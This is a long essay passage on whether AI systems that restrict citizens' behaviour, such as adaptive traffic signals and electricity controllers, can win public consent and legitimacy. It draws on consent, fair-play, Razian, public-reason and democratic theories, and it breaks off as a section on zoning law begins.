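# Public consent and legitimacy when an AI system coordinates society by restricting what citizens may do

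## What is being consented to: shared restrictions and AI coordinators

People can control collective problems such as crowded roads, overloaded power grids and epidemics only if most of them accept limits on what they do. Governments have long imposed such limits through speed laws, zoning codes, vaccination rules and charges for driving into a city centre, and have needed enough public acceptance to keep them in place. Software now helps impose some of these limits. An AI coordinator is an AI system that sets, allocates or enforces limits on many people's behaviour to reach a collective goal. A restriction is a limit on what a person may do, backed by a penalty, a charge or a technical block.

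An AI system that coordinates society by restricting what citizens may do raises the factual question of whether people would accept its restrictions and the moral question of whether the system, or whoever runs it, has any right to impose them. Surveys, trials and compliance records provide evidence about acceptance, but they cannot settle the moral question, because people have at times accepted many restrictions that nobody had the right to impose.

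### Coordination and collective action

Some shared problems need almost no restriction. It matters little which side of the road a country drives on, so long as everyone drives on the same side, and once they do, nobody gains by switching. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of convention on such cases in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Convention* (2007), Lewis took a convention to be an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, one that sustains itself because each person prefers to conform as long as the others do.

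Sweden tested this on 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by the American highway official David Baldwin, records that the move took some 220,000 new or replaced signs, about 800 altered traffic signals, a halt to traffic of five hours in most places and 28 in Stockholm, and nearly 150,000 volunteers at busy crossings in the first days. Almost all of this effort went into telling people what to do and when, rather than forcing them to do it. The average driver relapsed at least once, probably out of habit, since a driver alone on the left gains nothing by being there. The law had to choose a side and a date, but after that drivers complied mostly out of self-interest.

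The entry *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines collective action problems as situations where every member of a group does better if all of them do a certain thing than if none does, but where their conflicting interests threaten to leave everyone worse off. In a coordination problem, by contrast, the only obstacle is a lack of information. Free riding is the most familiar kind of collective action problem, and three conditions tend to produce it: a person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, that person loses more by contributing than they get back, and one person's choice has little effect on what others choose. A limit on water use in a drought meets all three conditions. Each user gains by breaking the limit, whatever the others do, but if enough users break it, the reservoir empties.

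A group can address a collective action problem in three broad ways. It can change what its members are able to do, for instance by fencing a common pasture. It can change the consequences, with penalties for those who don't contribute. Or it can change what people want, through persuasion and social norms. Fences and penalties are restrictions that work on people who would rather not comply, whereas persuasion leaves those people free to carry on. This matters more as groups grow. In David Hume's example, from around 1740, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow and watch each other, but a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Willing contributors can also drop out once they see others taking advantage of them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "sucker effect".

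The ecologist Garrett Hardin's remedy for overused commons was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Dagger quotes the phrase in *Free Riders* when explaining why voluntary campaigns to cut driving and energy use so often fail. Hardin slightly overstated his case, because outside coercion is not always necessary. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented groups that looked after shared fisheries, pastures and similar resources with neither state regulation nor private ownership. Sanctions also require the group to pay for monitoring and punishment. But for a city or a national grid, where most users are strangers, the solution usually includes some restriction that binds the unwilling.

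### One hundred households and one power line

Suppose one hundred households share a power line that carries 300 kW. At 6 p.m. each household wants 4 kW for cooking and heating, or 400 kW in total. If they all take what they want, the line trips and nobody has power.

Several rules would prevent this.

| Rule at 6 p.m. | Load on the line | What a household gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every household drops from 4 kW to 3 kW | 100 × 3 = 300 kW | A quarter of its power, every evening |
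| The same 25 households wait until later | 75 × 4 = 300 kW | Nothing for 75 households; the whole hour, every evening, for the other 25 |
| A different 25 households wait each evening, in turn | 75 × 4 = 300 kW | The whole hour, one evening in four |

All three rules keep the power on and make full use of the line. (Postponement works only if the other households have come down to 200 kW by later in the evening, when the 25 households will want 100 kW.) An engineer who knows only the line's capacity has no reason to prefer one rule to another, but the households do. A quarter less heating means a slightly cooler room, but an oven that needs the full 4 kW may be useless at 3 kW. A family with small children may be unable to eat at nine, and someone on a home dialysis machine cannot wait at all. Efficiency narrows the choice to rules that keep the line working, but it does not settle which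 households bear the limit.

The case also shows why agreeing to a rule is not the same as keeping to it. Suppose the households have adopted the quarter cut, and the line tolerates a small overload, tripping only above 310 kW. Count each kilowatt as worth one point to a household and a blackout as zero. A household that quietly draws 4 kW scores 4 instead of 3, provided no more than nine others are cheating. If exactly ten others are cheating, its extra kilowatt brings the line down and it loses 3 points. If more than ten are, the line fails whatever it does. So, writing *k* for the number of other cheats, cheating pays whenever

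P(*k* ≤ 9) > 3 × P(*k* = 10).

A household that expects its neighbours to be mostly honest can easily conclude that cheating is in its interest. If its neighbours all reason the same way, together they black out the street. This is a free rider problem, but not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cheating is the better choice whatever others do, because here one household's cheating can occasionally cause the blackout.

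Even with perfect honesty, people would disagree about which rule to adopt. Game theorists model such disagreements with a game called the "battle of the sexes". Two people want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Meeting at a given restaurant is worth 2 to the person who prefers it and 1 to the other, and failing to meet is worth nothing to either. Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, classes this as a collective action problem because interests conflict, while other writers call games with a partial conflict "impure" coordination problems. If the two choose at random separately, with odds such that neither could do better by changing theirs alone, they often miss each other and each can expect only 2/3. If both follow a single coin toss, they always meet and each can expect 3/2. The rota in the table spreads the burden in much the same way.

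According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of later work on Lewis, a traffic signal works on the same principle, because drivers on crossing roads match their actions to a shared signal. Unlike a fair coin, a traffic signal can favour one road over another through its timing. When a program computes that timing, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each driver's wait.

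### Consent, support, legitimacy and authorisation

Suppose 80 of the 100 households vote for the quarter cut and 20 vote against. The plan has public support, since most people favour it, but it does not have everyone's consent. Consent is a person's own voluntary and informed agreement to be bound, so the 80 cannot give it on behalf of the 20. Most large restrictions are in this position, which makes consent in the strict sense a demanding standard for any society-wide system, with or without AI.

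Authorisation, by contrast, is the act by which a recognised body, such as a legislature or an electorate, grants a power and sets its limits. It can exist where public support is doubtful or absent. Baldwin reports that 83 percent of voters in a 1955 Swedish plebiscite wanted to keep driving on the left. In May 1963 parliament voted by almost six to one to move to the right anyway. Opinion may have shifted in those eight years, so the plebiscite doesn't prove that most Swedes still objected, but parliament acted without a popular vote supporting the move. Nearly two months after drivers switched sides, a poll found 57 percent in favour and 20 percent opposed. Baldwin wondered whether this was "only acceptance of the inevitable", and the poll cannot rule that out.

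The earlier vote may have been unwise. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right, and the economist Felix Rösel told Popular Science that an earlier switch could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. Public support is therefore poor evidence that an arrangement is good. But a good result would not have given just anyone the authority to impose the change.

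Legitimacy has two meanings that people often confuse. Perceived, or descriptive, legitimacy is the belief among those subject to a power that it is rightfully held and used. The sociologist Max Weber made this belief central to his account of why people obey. Normative legitimacy is whether the power is morally entitled to rule, whatever people believe. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a widely held view that a state can be an effective authority, claiming a right to rule and getting enough people to comply, without having that right. Even John Locke, who thought nobody could come under another's political power without consenting, did not think consent made every use of that power legitimate.

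People can believe an institution is legitimate when it is not entitled to its power. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point to Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap between perceived and actual legitimacy to be wider for automated decision systems, because people grow reluctant to question an institution that has become part of daily life, computed decisions seem objective, and companies often keep the workings secret. If that is right, a high approval rating for an AI coordinator should reassure people less than the same rating for a town council whose minutes they can read. The argument is plausible, but it only describes tendencies, and three corporate scandals do not show how large the gap is for any AI system.

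Good performance can also fail to convince people that an authority is legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses social media as an example. Platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri concludes that a benevolent, well-functioning AI could face a full crisis of perceived legitimacy. The power line example shows that good performance doesn't establish moral legitimacy either. A resident who secretly wired a controller into the street's supply and cut every house's power by a quarter would have solved the problem and shared the burden equally, but would have had no right to impose the cut.

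### Four jobs an AI coordinator may hold

How much there is to consent to depends on what the system does. Four jobs are worth keeping apart.

- Choosing the goal: on the power line, this might be to avoid a blackout, to keep bills low or to cut emissions.
- Writing the rule: a quarter cut for everyone, say, or postponement for some.
- Allocating the burden: deciding which 25 households wait tonight.
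- Enforcing: detecting a household that takes too much and fining it, or switching off its oven.

The items on this list overlap. A rule that imposes an equal cut leaves almost nothing to allocate, while a rule that "some households shall wait" leaves nearly all of the allocation undecided. A goal as vague as "keep the grid stable at reasonable cost" also delegates much of the rule-writing. A legislature could therefore think it had delegated only a technical task when it had delegated the choice of who goes without.

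Adaptive traffic signals are the most visible AI coordinators in use today, and they mainly allocate waiting time under an existing rule. Traffic law requires drivers to stop at red, and the software influences who waits and for how long. In some cities, the software only advises. Google's Green Light project models traffic from Google Maps data and recommends changes to existing signal plans. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that the project covered 114 junctions in Boston by May 2025 and that city engineers could implement a recommendation in as little as five minutes. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* also describes the AI's output as recommendations. If engineers can refuse a recommendation, they still decide how waiting time is allocated, at least formally.

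In Israel, the software changes the lights itself. At about 170 AI-based signals, cameras measure queues up to 100 metres from the junction and an algorithm adjusts the timing in real time. According to Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads*, the state road company found an average saving of 25 seconds per vehicle at 25 sampled junctions. Measuring the saving per vehicle involves a choice of goal, because a full bus counts for no more than a car with one person in it. An official at the company conceded that saving a driver 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if the driver loses them at the next.

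A system in Beijing's Haidian district combines two of the jobs, allocation and the detection half of enforcement. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes AI signal control at 19 junctions, where a large model produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and the system can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. At 13 of these junctions, average speed reportedly rose by about 21 percent and a congestion index fell by about 19 percent, though the newspaper doesn't explain how these were measured. The same platform follows vehicles from camera to camera, so if a driver makes an illegal U-turn out of one camera's clear view, another can still identify them. Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026) reports that Dubai plans to connect all its signals to a single control centre and use AI to adjust them, which would extend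 allocation to a whole city.

Remote control of household electricity use combines allocation and enforcement even more closely. When a supplier remotely turns down a customer's air conditioning at a peak hour, the same command selects the house and imposes the limit, so the customer has no separate chance to disobey and risk a fine. Customers usually enrol in these schemes and can sometimes override them, so they have at least some opportunity to consent or refuse.

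Drivers do not enrol in a traffic signal system, and a driver who dislikes the timing can only take another road. In Vancouver, the city can withdraw from its Green Light agreement with Google, but individual drivers cannot opt out. The city made the agreement without competitive bidding and can leave on 60 days' notice, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

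One could reply that nobody consented to the old fixed timers either. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued similarly that AI creates no new need for legitimation when it works inside a system that was already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt argue instead that a new relationship of power arises whenever automation changes who makes the decisions or what kind of power they hold, and that the old authorisation doesn't automatically cover it. Under their test, the result depends on the signal, which seems right. A Boston engineer who accepts a better timing plan is doing much the same job as before, but a network that follows individual cars across junctions has a power the fixed timer never had, and permission to run traffic lights does not obviously extend to it.

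As far as governments have announced, no AI system yet does all four jobs for a whole society. In the deployments above, people still choose the goals and make the traffic laws, and the software covers only a set of junctions or a supplier's customers. Evidence about public consent to an AI coordinator therefore has to come from signals that allocate, cameras that enforce, and older restrictions that people wrote and ran themselves. The evidence is thinnest for choosing the goal, which is the job with the highest stakes and one that none of these systems has been given the power to do.

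## What could give an AI-run system the right to restrict people

Suppose a hundred households that share a power line install an AI controller. Each evening it estimates how much the line can carry, sets a limit for every home, and switches off the oven of any household that exceeds its limit. The street has had no blackouts since. One household never wanted the controller and would like back the 4 kW it lost. Philosophers have long asked what gives a state the right to restrict people who object, and the same question applies to switching off this household's oven. Their main answers lead to different conclusions about the controller.

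Any right to impose restrictions belongs to people rather than to software. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between those who make decisions through an automated system and those whom the decisions affect. The decision-makers include anyone whose choices about design, deployment or use substantially affect other people. On the street, they are the firm that built the controller, the residents' association that bought it and the engineer who adjusts it. Each of them needs some entitlement to their role.

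### Individual consent

John Locke gave the best-known version of the argument from consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689):

1. People are naturally free and equal, so nobody starts life under another person's political power.
2. Free people can come under such power only by agreeing to it.
3. A government therefore has authority only over people who have agreed to it.

By this standard, the controller may limit only the households that signed up. The line can handle ten households drawing their full 4 kW, whether they cheat or openly refuse, but it fails if an eleventh does the same. But a household that refuses early gets both its full 4 kW and a working line, so every household has a reason to refuse.

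Locke knew that few people ever formally agree to their government, so he argued that anyone who uses a government's territory, even just by travelling on its highways, tacitly consents to its laws while there. David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep and supposedly consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. A household that stays on its street after the controller arrives is in much the same position, unless it can realistically move or get its power elsewhere.

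A. John Simmons, a philosopher in Locke's tradition, made the test more exact in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Silence can count as consent, for example when a chairman proposes a new meeting time, asks for objections and hears none. But people must know that someone is asking for their consent, they must have time and an easy way to object, and objecting must not seriously harm them. Living in a country meets almost none of these conditions, and Simmons concluded that most citizens have no general obligation to obey their state. A residents' association could meet the conditions better than a state does by writing to each household, allowing a month for replies, and continuing to supply those who say no.

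Even when people agree, their agreement has limits. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) cites Locke's demand that legislators govern by published standing laws, not by "extemporary decrees". A controller that computes new restrictions every evening comes close to ruling by decree, unless the association publishes the method behind them and keeps it stable.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people's consent to automated systems is often neither informed nor voluntary. People cannot consent to a system they don't know about, and companies often keep their systems secret. Even a fully published model may be too complex for most people to follow. To be properly informed, people would arguably also need to know what data the developers used and how the system is likely to treat someone like them.

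Stone and Mittelstadt's objection about choice seems stronger than their objection about knowledge. Patients consent to anaesthesia without understanding the pharmacology, so consent cannot require complete technical understanding. But a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use a risk-assessment tool. If every bank scores applicants by algorithm, someone who needs a loan has no alternative, and a school without algorithmic admissions may exist but be too far away. Poorer people have fewer alternatives. On the street, for example, a rich household can buy a battery. A system that relies on consent will therefore tend to lack authority over the people who cannot avoid it. Alternatives may also disappear over time as people come to depend on the system. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems, where going without the service is a reasonable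 choice.

### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, proposed in 1955 that people can acquire obligations to a shared scheme without promising anything. John Rawls developed the idea in 1964. The argument runs:

1. Members of a group limit their own freedom under common rules, and this restraint produces a benefit.
2. Anyone who takes the benefit but ignores the rules exploits the restraint of the others.
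3. Those who have held back therefore have a right that the people who benefit do the same.

This argument fits the power line well. The household that wants its 4 kW back can have a working oven only because 99 others are using less. Its obligation is to those neighbours, and the controller only enforces its share on their behalf. But Rawls required the scheme to be just. If the same 25 households have to wait every evening, they can fairly say they owe the other 75 nothing.

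Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people could use this principle to impose debts on each other. In his example, your neighbours find a public address system, start broadcasting entertainment, and assign each resident one day a year to run it. By the time your turn comes, you have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day, and that even if you did, it would not follow that your neighbours could force you.

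Simmons answered by separating accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. The person at the window merely receives a broadcast that would have gone out anyway. A household on the power line does more, because it deliberately plugs in its oven. But the household might reply that it accepted only the electricity it pays for, and never the scheme that prevents blackouts, which it cannot refuse. Most of the benefits an AI coordinator could bring, such as clear roads or a lower rate of infection, are also hard to refuse. Rawls later gave up fair play as a general account of why citizens must obey, because most citizens have never voluntarily accepted their state's benefits in this sense.

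The principle of fair play more convincingly explains why people should cooperate with an existing fair scheme than why a particular firm or official has the right to set one up.

### Raz and the highly competent controller

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the most favourable to AI, because it makes authority depend on how well the subjects do by following it. His argument, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), can be set out as follows:

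1. People already have reasons for action, including their own interests and their duties to others.
2. The job of an authority is to help people act on those reasons.
3. If a person would act on them better by following an authority's directives than by deciding alone, the directives do that job.
4. The authority then has a legitimate claim on that person in those matters, and its directives replace the person's own weighing of the reasons.

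Raz called this the "normal way" to establish authority. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, a book chapter on algorithms and democracy, gives the example of a wildlife tour guide. The guide decides when the group must leave the animals, and a tourist who reconsiders each instruction defeats the purpose of having a guide.

The controller seems to satisfy this test easily. Suppose the line can carry 280 kW on a mild evening and 320 kW on a freezing one, because cold air cools the cables. If all 100 households keep to 3 kW, they overload the line by 20 kW on the mild evening, twice the overload it tolerates, and leave 20 kW unused on the freezing one, when they most want heat. The controller has the line's readings, so it sets the limit at 2.8 kW on the mild evening and 3.2 kW on the freezing one. Even a public-spirited household could not do this alone, because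 it cannot measure the line or see what the others are drawing.

Raz's argument depends on more than self-interest, because a household that cares only about its own oven may still do better by cheating. Raz also counted moral reasons, and the household has a moral reason not to cut off a neighbour's dialysis machine, whether or not it cares about the neighbour.

The theory can also explain why a minority should comply, because it doesn't need anyone's agreement. And it limits authority to the people and subjects where the authority helps. Raz thought a government might have authority over most people about the safety of drugs but none over an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, the controller could have authority over most households' ovens but none over the dialysis patient's machine, because the patient knows the machine's needs better. Raz later added that an authority must deal with matters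 where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. That seems true of keeping a shared line running but not of choosing a spouse.

Raz also partly explains why one controller should have authority rather than another. An authority that coordinates people must be able to get them to follow it, however good its plan is. If the households already follow one controller, a rival with slightly better software would only cause confusion.

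Some political decisions may have no correct answer. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* discusses the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who argues that most political decisions lack enough evidence to show which option is best. The controller can measure how much power the line will carry, but no measurement shows whether a quarter less power for everyone is better than one evening in four without an oven. Peter therefore proposes a hybrid in which legitimate decisions follow what ought to be done when someone can establish it. When nobody can, legitimacy depends on settling people's conflicting claims democratically. The controller would then determine the line's capacity, and the households would choose the rule. This division is attractive, but people will also disagree about which questions have a correct answer.

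### Competence and the question of who may rule

Stone and Mittelstadt raise a more basic objection, which follows the philosopher Seth Lazar in distinguishing who holds power from how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, efficiency, fairness and expertise mostly concern how someone uses power, and none of them explains why that person should have it.

Their example is a friend who buys on impulse and likes risky investments. You invest well, care about your friend, and would manage the money carefully and fairly. You would make better decisions, but you have no right to take over the account. Similarly, being good at picking the fastest queue in a supermarket doesn't entitle you to choose other people's queues.

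A follower of Raz can reply, with good reason, that Raz's theory already rules out the takeover because it is important for people to make their own decisions about personal finance. The example concerns a private problem, since your friend can run a bank account alone, even if badly. It therefore tells us less about collective problems such as running a shared power line, which no household can do alone.

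But another form of the objection still holds. Suppose the resident secretly wires in a controller before the residents' association can install an equally good one. Raz's test is about results and whom people follow, so the secret controller seems to pass once the households adapt to it. Yet the neighbours still have a moral complaint against the resident, and Stone and Mittelstadt would say that better performance cannot answer it.

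Even if the secret controller has no right to restrict the neighbours, they could reasonably leave it running overnight to keep their electricity on, and decide in the morning who should be in charge. Good ends can make a particular use of power permissible without giving anyone the right to hold that power. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that it was right to enforce laws against murder in apartheid South Africa, although the regime was plainly illegitimate.

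Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, reach a similar view from the practice of government. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and argue, without taking a position on how good AI systems may become, that some governing decisions must stay with people who can answer for them. If they are right, improving the system's output will not remove the need for someone to be accountable. A defender of Raz could still ask how much accountability is worth when the accountable official makes worse decisions and people die as a result. Engin and colleagues accept part of this point, since they say a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes.

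### Public reason

Rawls's later work starts from the fact that people who are all reasonable disagree about religion, morality and how to live. His argument about legitimate power goes roughly like this:

1. Citizens are free and equal, and reasonable citizens will go on disagreeing about fundamental values.
2. Those who use political power over such citizens owe them a justification that they could accept despite the disagreement.
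3. Political power is therefore legitimate only under a constitution whose essential parts all reasonable citizens could endorse.

The reasons that can support such a constitution are "public reasons", such as equal basic rights, common sense and uncontroversial science. Legitimacy depends on what people could reasonably accept, not on whether they actually agreed, so the theory avoids Hume's objection about the sleeping passenger.

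On the street, public reason rules out some limits. The association could not use one religion's ban on cooking to justify switching off ovens on its holy day, because households outside that religion have no reason to accept the ban. Public reason also supports sparing the dialysis patient, because everyone can accept the importance of staying alive. But it does not determine which of the remaining rules to adopt. One resident would give up a hot dinner every fourth evening to keep the house warm on the others, while another would rather have a slightly cooler house and eat on time, and both preferences are reasonable.

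Stone and Mittelstadt call public reason incomplete for this kind of question. Rawls meant it mainly for the basic design of society, where he expected citizens to share enough ground to reach an answer. Automated systems raise narrower questions, such as how much bias or risk to tolerate. If a tool predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for example, a stricter threshold means jailing more people who would have done no harm, and a looser one means releasing more who will. People weigh these errors differently because they disagree about the effects of prison and the value of safety, and no shared principle sets the exact threshold.

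Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reason may work for a fairly uniform group, such as the members of a profession, or for a system that has become part of society's basic structure. An AI coordinator that allocated electricity or limited movement for a whole country would probably be part of that structure. Public reason could then provide grounds for requiring equal basic rights under the system and forbidding some goals altogether, but it would not settle most decisions about who waits and for how long.

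### Democratic authorisation

Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff, two philosophers of democracy, start from a different complaint about power. As Stone and Mittelstadt present it, the argument is:

1. People who live together cannot avoid rules that limit some of them.
2. The objectionable thing about power is that it lets some people decide for others and so makes them unequal.
3. If everyone has equal influence over a decision, nobody stands above anyone else in making it.
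4. Decisions that people make with equal influence can therefore be legitimate even for those who disagree.

If the street votes 80 to 20 for the controller, every voter has had an equal say, so the household that wants its 4 kW back cannot complain that its neighbours ruled over it as superiors. It could make that complaint against the secret installer, however good the device, because the installer gave residents no say.

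The weakness appears if 75 households vote that the other 25 must wait every evening. Everyone has one vote, so influence is formally equal, but if the 75 always vote together, the 25 can never change the result. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that democratic authorisation does not guarantee fair outcomes, because its purpose is to correct unequal power. If the households also want fair rules, they need additional safeguards, such as protected rights or a requirement to rotate the burden.

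Millions of people cannot vote on every setting, so representatives have to decide, which gives them more influence than the people they represent. Kolodny responds that representatives should be made to depend on the public through elections, clear policy promises and ways to contest decisions. Real democracies also fall short of equal influence because money and education are unequally distributed. Viehoff treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect vote can still confer some legitimacy, though a process can be so unequal that it confers none.

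The objection that voters lack expertise is the most relevant to AI, since most voters cannot design a controller. Stone and Mittelstadt compare the problem to insurance. A parliament decides who may sell insurance, how much capital they must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and insurers set premiums within those limits. A legislature could authorise an AI coordinator in the same way and leave the technical work to experts.

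The comparison works only if the limits are specific enough to settle the important choices, and a vague goal such as a stable grid is not. Customers can also sometimes change insurers, while people served by a single power line cannot switch. Even so, democratic authorisation has an advantage over the other theories for society-wide restrictions, because it can bind people who disagree without treating them as having agreed. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about it for this reason.

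A stricter version would give communities a veto. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) draws on early modern Protestant political thought to argue that local bodies such as tenant councils should have the standing to refuse algorithmic tools, and that individuals should have a right to resist systems that intrude on conscience. This protects minorities better than a majority vote, but a broad right of refusal would bring back the problem of the eleventh household.

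### Opacity and the duty to explain

Suppose the street has voted properly for a controller, and a household is told that its limit is 2.4 kW while next door gets 3.6 kW. Both limits may be what the approved rule requires, but if the household cannot find out why they differ, it cannot tell whether the controller is applying the rule or ignoring it.

Worries of this kind led Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, to a general argument about government by algorithm. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in decisions, even if people still formally make them. He adapts a problem that the philosopher David Estlund raised about rule by experts: if good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people know better how to reach them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place and replies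 with an argument of his own:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon warehouses, where software stores goods wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a kitchen appliance. The method is efficient and its purpose is easy to grasp, but workers cannot find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually become just as hard to understand as governments adopt one useful system after another.

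Danaher argues that citizens need more than the rough idea of a system's purpose that the warehouse workers have, because governments coerce people and must let them examine the factors behind a decision. He doesn't ask for a detailed account of every calculation. Even this moderate standard is hard to meet because firms and agencies keep secrets, people often cannot tell why a machine-learning system produced a result, and each new program runs on top of many others.

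Danaher sees benefits in algorithms, such as smart electricity grids, and thinks they might find tax evaders more reliably, and perhaps with less bias, than officials do. He therefore doubts that people should resist algocracy outright, but he also doubts that human review and similar measures can fully restore participation. His premise that legitimate decisions need both participation and comprehension is open to question. Few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but many would still regard its decisions as legitimate if elected representatives set its task and can change it.

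Abiri takes a narrower objection, about the reasons for individual decisions, from Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari. They argue that public authority requires publicity, meaning that officials must connect a decision to the relevant facts and rules in a way the affected person can follow. A machine-learning system may instead classify people by their statistical resemblance to others. If the controller gives a household 2.4 kW because its usage looks like that of past cheats, the prediction may be accurate, but the household has not cheated. The objection is strongest where a machine replaces an official who used to explain decisions, and weaker where nobody gave reasons before, as when an official recognises a face in a photograph.

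Lazar turns this requirement into a duty. According to Abiri, Lazar holds that those who design and deploy powerful automated systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether they are governing legitimately. In the street example, the household needs to know who approved the controller, what rule it follows, which facts about the household affected the limit, and how to correct them. A list of the model's parameters would not be enough. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether explanations make people more willing to accept a decision.

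*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. It adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so standards for human government may not apply to them. The point about opacity is plausible, because a secret formula that nobody needs to check does little harm. But the doubt about algorithms' obligations matters much less if, as Stone and Mittelstadt hold, it is the people who build and run the system who need legitimacy, since those people have obligations whether or not the software does.

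### AI inside institutions that already have authority

Johannes Himmelreich holds that AI creates no new need for legitimation when it works inside a system that is already coercive. One practical advantage of this position is that legislatures would not have to approve every new program used by courts, tax offices and road authorities, which already have legal powers.

Stone and Mittelstadt partly agree. They assume that an existing legitimate power needs no second authorisation, so a firm that screens job applicants by algorithm may already have all the authority it needs. Like Himmelreich, they want existing legislatures and regulators, rather than new bodies, to bring AI under democratic control. They disagree with him about cases where automation creates a new relationship of power, as they think it did with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They argue that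 its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state, and that judges who relied on its scores exercised their own power in a new and less transparent way.

Suppose the street's residents once voted for a mechanical switch that limits every house to 3 kW. If the association replaces the switch with software that does the same, Himmelreich seems right that nothing new needs approval. If the software starts to infer who is at home and cuts power to houses it judges to be empty, the old vote doesn't cover it, because the software is using new information to make a choice the residents never delegated. Many real changes will fall between these cases, and Stone and Mittelstadt give no precise test for when a decision process has become "substantially different". In practice, much may depend on who decides whether a change is only a software update.

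### Abiri and legitimacy as public recognition

All these theories concern whether power is rightful. Abiri focuses on perceived legitimacy, or whether people believe power is rightful. He separates this from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems safe and getting them to pursue the right objectives. People can accept that a system pursues a sensible goal and still question someone's right to choose that goal for them, so progress on alignment alone cannot prevent a crisis of legitimacy.

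Abiri proposes three principles for winning public recognition. Integration means putting the rules for AI in places that a community already treats as authoritative, such as statutes, agency rulemaking or, on the street, the residents' general meeting. Familiarity means that people can recognise and anticipate how the system will govern them, helped by a plain-language rulebook, stable categories and a record of changes. Contestation means a credible review in which someone impartial can reconsider a decision and correct it.

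Abiri also proposes a "public constitutional AI". Anthropic, an AI company, has trained models to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Under Abiri's proposal, a political community would write and revise such a document through public procedures. He thinks private procedures cannot provide the same legitimacy. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about online posts, may make those decisions more orderly, but it cannot justify giving Meta so much power over public speech.

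Critics of this approach object that the public can be mistaken, though they accept that recognition is useful. Stone and Mittelstadt note that institutions need public support to keep operating, and that campaigners can exploit this, as they did when they attacked Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour.

Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal formalities alone raised perceived legitimacy among respondents in China, even for online censorship and without guaranteed rights or independent courts, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The finding suggests that an AI coordinator could gain acceptance by publishing orderly rules that protect nobody. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing" and insists that representation must be credible and that reviewers must have real power to change decisions.

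With those conditions, his principles come close to democratic authorisation and Lazar's duty of explanation, and a government could try to satisfy all of them with the same institutions. They can still give different results when a deception succeeds. If the controller's manufacturer rigged the residents' vote and nobody found out, the residents would recognise the controller just as readily as after an honest vote, but they would have had no influence over it.

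## Authorisation by law: how zoning was accepted and what can be delegated to a machine

Zoning divides a town into districts and limits what owners may build in each one. In September 1921, 48 American cities and towns had a zoning ordinance. By January 1926 at least 425 did, and more than half of the country's urban population lived in them. These counts appear in the Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), a model law that a federal committee wrote for state legislatures to copy. Few landowners had individually consented to the new limits, and some said the limits had destroyed most of their land's value. Zoning still became ordinary law, through the kind of democratic authorisation that a government might also use for an AI coordinator.

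### New York's bargain of 1916

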